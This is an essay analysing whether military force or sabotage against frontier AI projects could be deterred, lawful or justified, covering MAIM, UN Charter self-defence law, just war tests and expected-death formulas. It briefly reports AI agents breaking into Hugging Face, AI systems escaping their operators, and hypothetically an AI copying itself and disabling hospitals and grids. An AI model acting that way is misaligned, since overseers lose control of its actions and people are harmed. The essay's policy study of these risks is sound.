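In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and other businesses in the region lost online services, and Amazon urged customers to move their work elsewhere in the world. A few cheap drones disabled data centres owned by one of the world's richest companies, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such sites are easy to hit.

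These attacks caused a lot of disruption, but they are weak evidence about stopping a frontier AI project because the victims were running ordinary services that they could move elsewhere. A developer that lost a site the size of Colossus 2 would struggle to find another million chips wired together for training, but it could keep copies of its models at other sites and resume on smaller clusters. No attacker is publicly known to have tried to stop a large training run.

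### Why a shift in power can start a war

The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell attribute preventive attacks, despite their high risks and small gains, to a commitment problem. A rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong.

Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 100. The weakening state could get 50 today but expects to get only 20 once its rival pulls ahead. A war now would preserve its position but cost it 15, leaving it with 35. Both sides would do better with a permanent 40–60 split than with war, but once the rival was stronger, it could break that deal and concede only 20. The weakening state therefore fights, even though each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

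More generally, let s be what the state would lose from the shift in power, e the chance that an attack prevents the shift, and w the cost of the war. The state gains by attacking when

e × s > w

In the example, s is 30 and w is 15, so the attack must have a better than even chance of working. This is why MAIM's critics focus so heavily on whether sabotage would succeed.

The risk of war also depends on how fast power shifts. If the shift is slow, the rising state can keep making small concessions that are worth more to its rival than a war, but a sudden jump leaves no time for that. Automated AI research might produce such a jump, so it could make war more tempting as well as making sanctions less effective.

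The rising state could reassure its rival by giving up the strength itself instead of promising not to use it. A verified halt would do this, because a rival can check whether a large training run is going on today but not how a government will behave in ten years.

### Two nuclear powers

Nuclear weapons make w enormous. Suppose the attacker would lose 1,000 on the same scale in a nuclear war, and an attack carries a 5% risk of starting one. That adds 50 to the expected loss, more than the attacker could gain even if the attack were certain to succeed.

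In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that might push a state towards preventive war. They consider both states that want to keep AI's advantages for themselves and states that want to deny them to a rival, so the attacker might be the country that is ahead.

Rendall and colleagues cite that work to explain why they doubt that either superpower would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough, and both countries have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks as harmless as training a computer program.

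Even a cyberattack might be too risky. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage of its AI, and that China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

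Rendall and colleagues still don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and leaders might do so again if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. In the example, if leaders expected to lose 500 from the shift instead of 30, even an attack with a 50% chance of success would look worthwhile. A crisis over Taiwan could also turn into a war over AI without either side planning it, because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

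Katzke and Futerman fear that Chinese leaders might expect a limited strike, perhaps even with a small nuclear weapon, to avoid provoking full retaliation. That expectation might be wrong, because AI data centres also serve hospitals, banks and armed forces, and the victim could easily mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Russia is another worry because, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, a country with a weak AI industry might see war as its only option if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders in AI or stealing their models.

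Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, concludes from RAND's work on preventive attack that warning leaders about extremely powerful AI might raise the risk of war, because they are more likely to start a war over AI if they believe it will be that powerful. But a treaty also depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. A campaign that convinced them of the threat without offering a workable agreement could leave everyone worse off.

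Middle powers would be in the weakest position. Among the likely founders of the coalition that Amadori and colleagues propose, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and a superpower would probably assume they were bluffing if they threatened to bomb data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia. A threat to use the coalition's right of self-defence would be much more believable against a small holdout, especially if the superpowers had already joined.

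### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China would replace the threat of sabotage with a formal promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI, stay close enough to the frontier that it had no reason to panic, and protect society against AI-assisted attacks and accidents.

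His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps over a fairly long time. No country would then have a single moment to seize control of the world, and the more pressing dangers would be AI systems that escaped their operators or terrorists with AI-designed pathogens. Writing early in 2026, he expected the first serious incidents within months, and the break-in at Hugging Face later that year suggests he was right about that.

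Mazarr also thinks MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained much by striking first. He therefore wants to hide, disperse and defend AI facilities so that no attacker could knock them out. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They aim to make sure that the United States survives the race with its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

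Resilience to hackers and pandemics would lower the risk of war if AI progress stayed gradual. It would do little about a holdout that was about to build an AI nobody could control, because it might not help against a superintelligence.

Hiding and scattering chips would also make an arms-control regime harder to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay exposed so that rivals can threaten them, and Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in declared facilities so that inspectors can watch them. Hiding and scattering the chips would prevent both. Air defences around declared sites and better protection for power grids and hospitals would not, so governments could adopt those parts of Mazarr's plan without giving up inspections. Delaney thinks governments should invest in verification whether or not they want to rely on threats, because a standoff in which neither side can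 tell what the other is doing is unlikely to last.

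## When, if ever, would force be lawful or justified?

Under present law, a government would almost certainly have no right to destroy a rival's data centre unless the UN Security Council authorised it. Whether an unlawful attack could still be justified depends much more on the circumstances.

### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against any state. *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) sets out two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Article 42, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself or an ally against an armed attack, as long as the force is necessary and proportionate. A state that claims self-defence must report to the Council and show that the exception applies.

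In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. A public threat to launch a missile strike on a training run is therefore illegal if the strike itself would be. Some versions of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depend on such threats for deterrence.

Economic pressure is much easier to defend than force. A state can generally refuse to sell chips to another unless a trade agreement obliges it to, and those agreements usually have exceptions for national security. States can also take countermeasures, but only against a state that has broken an obligation to them. These are normally unlawful steps, such as suspending a treaty or freezing a government's assets, meant to make that state comply. They must be proportionate and cannot involve force. A country that never joined an AI treaty does not breach it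 by training a large model, so a coalition could stop trading with it but would struggle to justify going further.

Stopping ships at sea would count as a use of force. In 1974 the UN General Assembly listed naval blockade as an act of aggression. Finucane and Ingber (2026), in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter*, argue that American attacks on neutral ships during the blockade of Iran point to Charter violations against four countries. A coalition that enforced a chip embargo with warships could likewise use force against the suppliers as well as the holdout. Cyberattacks are harder to classify. Malware that destroys thousands of chips probably counts as force, while malware that only slows a training run probably doesn't, although it may break other rules.

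### How close an attack has to be

Lawyers disagree about whether a state must wait for an attack to begin. It must under the strictest reading of Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A looser test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Webster's test would allow pre-emptive force against an attack that is about to happen, but not preventive force against a threat that may arise later. The ICJ has never ruled on whether pre-emptive force is lawful, according to the Law Gazette.

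Some lawyers would go further and let a state act in the "last window of opportunity". The law professor Michael Schmitt defends this view in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), but only if the enemy is able to attack and has committed itself to doing so, and waiting would leave the victim without an effective defence. If any condition is missing, Schmitt considers the attack preventive, and unlawful without the Security Council's approval. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have claimed such a right (the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel). The 120 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly opposed any loosening of Article 51.

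Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and defended the strike as a way to prevent a future Iraqi nuclear bomb. The UN Security Council condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the UN's voting record.

The case only partly resembles a secret AI project. The Council stressed that Iraq had accepted inspections of all its nuclear work and that inspectors were satisfied, so a state that kept inspectors out would have a weaker complaint if it were attacked. But the Council also noted that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and called on it to open its nuclear sites to inspection. A government that bombed foreign data centres while keeping its own closed to inspectors could expect a similar response.

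Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 tested the law again. Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon. Schmitt suggested that the attack might be lawful if Iran was likely to get one soon, though he accepted that reasonable lawyers could disagree. Opinio Juris objects that "soon" could mean a week or a year, which lets a government choose the answer it wants.

American and Israeli officials also called their February 2026 attack on Iran pre-emptive. Finucane (2026) argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the American letter to the UN failed to identify a legal basis for the attack. Many international lawyers agree that the attack was illegal, but *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) disputes this. Repeated attacks could eventually change the law, but only if other states came to accept them as lawful.

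### Can AI research be an armed attack?

Amadori and colleagues base their treaty's right of self-defence on the claim that egregiously dangerous AI research is an imminent threat, tantamount to an armed attack. Existing law gives this claim little support. The law professor Chris Gevers explains in the Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) that dangerous capabilities are not enough, because an attack has to be imminent. In Hindustan Times' *Lowering the threshold for the legal 'use of force'*, the lawyer Jyoti Singh similarly distinguishes an existential threat, which concerns what a state might do, from an armed attack, which is an act of violence. Singh adds that in 1996 the ICJ acknowledged a state's right to survive but did not treat it as a separate ground for using force.

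Even Schmitt's looser test would be hard to meet. The last window to act might close, since nobody may be able to stop a superintelligence once it exists. But the developer can't attack anyone with it before then, and if the danger is an accident, nobody has decided to attack. A self-defence claim would be stronger against a government that had announced a plan to subjugate its rivals. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) proposes that lawyers ask whether force is necessary instead of whether an attack is imminent. That would solve the timing problem, but a state claiming self-defence would still need an attack to defend itself against.

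A treaty could change, to a limited extent, when force is lawful between its members. A state can let foreign forces act on its territory and could arguably agree to this in advance, although lawyers dispute whether that consent survives if the government objects at the time of the attack. Under the law of treaties, an agreement creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and Article 103 of the Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties. Coalition members could therefore promise not to condemn one another's attacks, but they could not remove a non-member's protection under Article 2(4) or its right to defend itself.

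The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same difficulty. It invokes Article 51 even against states outside the treaty. It cites Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a precedent for attacking a state that has left. But that resolution did not authorise force, and it bound North Korea because the Security Council had adopted it. The draft's other precedents include Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran, which show that states attack weapons programmes but not that doing so is lawful. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law".

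If enough countries accepted a new rule about AI, it could in time become customary law and bind other countries too. But the middle-power treaty's self-defence clause might put off the countries that the coalition most needs. The treaty can hardly reach its population threshold without India, which, as Singh notes, has long favoured a narrow reading of self-defence. Indonesia, Nigeria and the Philippines could help to replace India, but all three belong to the Non-Aligned Movement.

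### The Security Council and the veto

A state that wants to use preventive force has a much sounder route through the Security Council. The Statesman notes that a UN panel rejected preventive self-defence in 2004. The panel said governments with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Council. The Council can authorise force before an armed attack, because under Article 39 it need only find a threat to international peace. Its decision would also bind countries that had never signed an AI treaty.

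If the United States and China led a regime together, they could ask the UN Security Council to act against a small holdout. Britain, France and Russia would each have a veto too, so all five permanent members would have to agree or abstain.

The Security Council could not authorise force against a permanent member such as the United States or China, because that member could veto the resolution. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on force. The General Assembly could recommend action by a two-thirds majority but not order it, and many lawyers doubt that its recommendation could make an otherwise illegal attack lawful. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could also veto any Security Council resolution condemning the attack.

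### Three projects and five ethical tests

A war can be unlawful and still be morally justified. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the UN Security Council's approval, and an independent commission later called the campaign illegal but legitimate. Philosophers have traditionally asked whether a war has a just cause, is a last resort, does no more harm than its aim can justify, has a reasonable chance of success, and has the approval of a legitimate authority. The table applies these tests to three AI projects.

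| Test | A small state's secret project | A superpower's open project | A project already out of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Only with good evidence that it could succeed | In doubt, especially if the attacker has a similar project | Strong |
| Last resort | Not while denying it chips might work | Not while a joint halt is possible | Perhaps within hours |
| Proportionality | Possible | Very unlikely, given the risk of nuclear war | Depends on where the AI is running |
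| Chance of success | Fair | Poor | Falls quickly once the AI copies itself |
| Legitimate authority | The Council could approve | The target would veto | The host government could ask for help |

The small state's secrecy is suspicious, but it also makes other states more likely to misjudge what it is doing. TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran* recalls that the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing weapons that did not exist, and that hundreds of thousands of Iraqi civilians died in the war. Spies who found a hidden data centre might not learn what it was training, and a government might hide one simply because its army used it. The case for force would be strongest against a state that had refused inspections, continued its work despite sanctions and left evidence that independent experts could check.

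When a superpower runs its project openly, the attacker's motives are a bigger problem than the evidence. A rival with a similar project would be protecting its own position as much as humanity, and it could hardly call force a last resort until it had offered to stop its own project too. The law professor Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that attacking Iran during negotiations was hardly "strictly necessary". The same objection would apply to an attack by the United States or China during their AI dialogue. A middle power with no frontier project would have a better claim to be acting for everyone, but it would have almost no chance of success.

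Using force against a project that is already out of control comes closest to ordinary self-defence. If an AI were shutting down hospitals and power grids abroad, the affected states might satisfy even the strict reading of Article 51, though lawyers would have to decide whether an act nobody had ordered could count as an armed attack. The host government would be in danger too, and if it invited foreign help, Article 2(4) would no longer be an obstacle. The case is harder if that government insists it can regain control. Loss of control also varies in severity. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing something nobody wanted, but bombing OpenAI's data centres in response would have been absurd.

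Civilians could suffer in all three cases. A fire at one French data centre in 2021 took more than 3.6 million webpages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Even in a lawful war, armed forces may attack only military objectives, and a site that trains commercial models might not be one. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also asks whether data-centre staff could become targets. Civilians normally lose their protection only while they take a direct part in fighting, so assassinating AI researchers would be very hard to defend.

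Scher and colleagues would require attacks to be proportionate and to spare civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". But if the mission is to prevent human extinction, almost any number of civilian deaths would look proportionate.

### Putting numbers on the decision

Let p be the chance that a project causes a catastrophe if nobody attacks it, s the chance that force prevents that catastrophe, and H the harm it would do. Let D be the direct damage from the attack, e the chance that it starts a wider war, and W the harm from that war. Force does more good than harm only if

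p × s × H > D + e × W

Suppose harm is measured in deaths and the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive. Suppose also that an attack on a small state's data centre would kill 1,000 people and carry a 1% risk of a war that would kill another 100,000. The right side comes to 2,000 expected deaths. If the attack has a 50% chance of working, it passes the test whenever the chance of extinction is above about one in two million.

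Those cost estimates may be too low. D'Alessandra reports that the war with Iran killed nearly 2,000 people in its first weeks and spread to several countries that had taken no part in the attack. But even if the costs were a hundred times higher, the threshold would be only about one in 20,000.

Against a superpower, the result depends heavily on the other guesses. The next table is based on the assumptions that a nuclear war would kill two billion people and that the direct damage is small enough to ignore.

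| Chance that force prevents extinction | Chance that it starts a nuclear war | Chance of extinction needed to justify force |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% | 48% |
| 10% | 50% | None is high enough |

Informed people could defend the estimates in any of these rows. The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If it would kill 100 million people instead of everyone, a 5% risk of nuclear war would cancel the whole benefit of an attack, even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain and the attack were sure to prevent it. On these numbers, a danger well short of extinction could not justify attacking a superpower.

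A government can also easily set s too high. An attack might destroy its target 80% of the time, but if another developer then caused the same catastrophe in three-quarters of those cases, s would be only 20%. The formula also compares force with doing nothing. If an inspection agreement had a 40% chance of preventing the catastrophe and force had a 50% chance, force would add only 10 percentage points. Counting only that gain moves a government from the first row of the table to the second.

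### When the assumed harm is vast

Few people would agree to kill a thousand others to avert a one-in-two-million chance of human extinction. The formula supports doing so because the loss of life in an extinction outweighs everything else in the calculation, and counting future generations would make that loss larger. The same reasoning could support bombing laboratories that study dangerous viruses, or launching a nuclear first strike. No intelligence service can distinguish a chance of one in two million from one in 200 million, so a leader who wanted to attack could always find an estimate high enough to justify it.

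Other governments could use the same argument, including against whoever used it first. As Gevers warns, if capability alone is enough, states decide for themselves when the Charter applies to them. Suppose a permissive rule led to ten attacks, each with a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people. The expected toll would be 200 million deaths, so the rule would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 2.4 percentage points to be worth having. A single attack can therefore look justified even though a general right to make such attacks would do more harm than good.

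This is a good reason not to rely on the formula alone. A government could also require an attack to pass the other ethical tests, and could refuse to act on any probability that it had no real evidence for.

Ruling out force would also be risky. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction, which amounts to 830 million expected deaths, is wholly inconsistent with how societies treat other dangers, such as those of nuclear power. They also think force has to remain possible because it may be the only way to deter a holdout state that wrongly believes superintelligence would be good for it.

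Governments might also attack regardless of the law. MIRI expects that states that understand the danger may strike first, and it presents its draft as a way to avoid this. Rules agreed in advance could well make an attack less likely, or at least keep it narrower than one that leaders improvised in a crisis.

These replies support keeping force available for an extreme case. Governments could do this without redefining AI research as an armed attack. They could publish their evidence and take it to the Security Council. If a veto blocked them and they still believed that extinction was close, they could use force, admit that they had broken the law, and let other states judge them afterwards. Claiming self-defence would give the next government a precedent for attacking on much weaker evidence, even if it would be more comfortable than admitting a breach.
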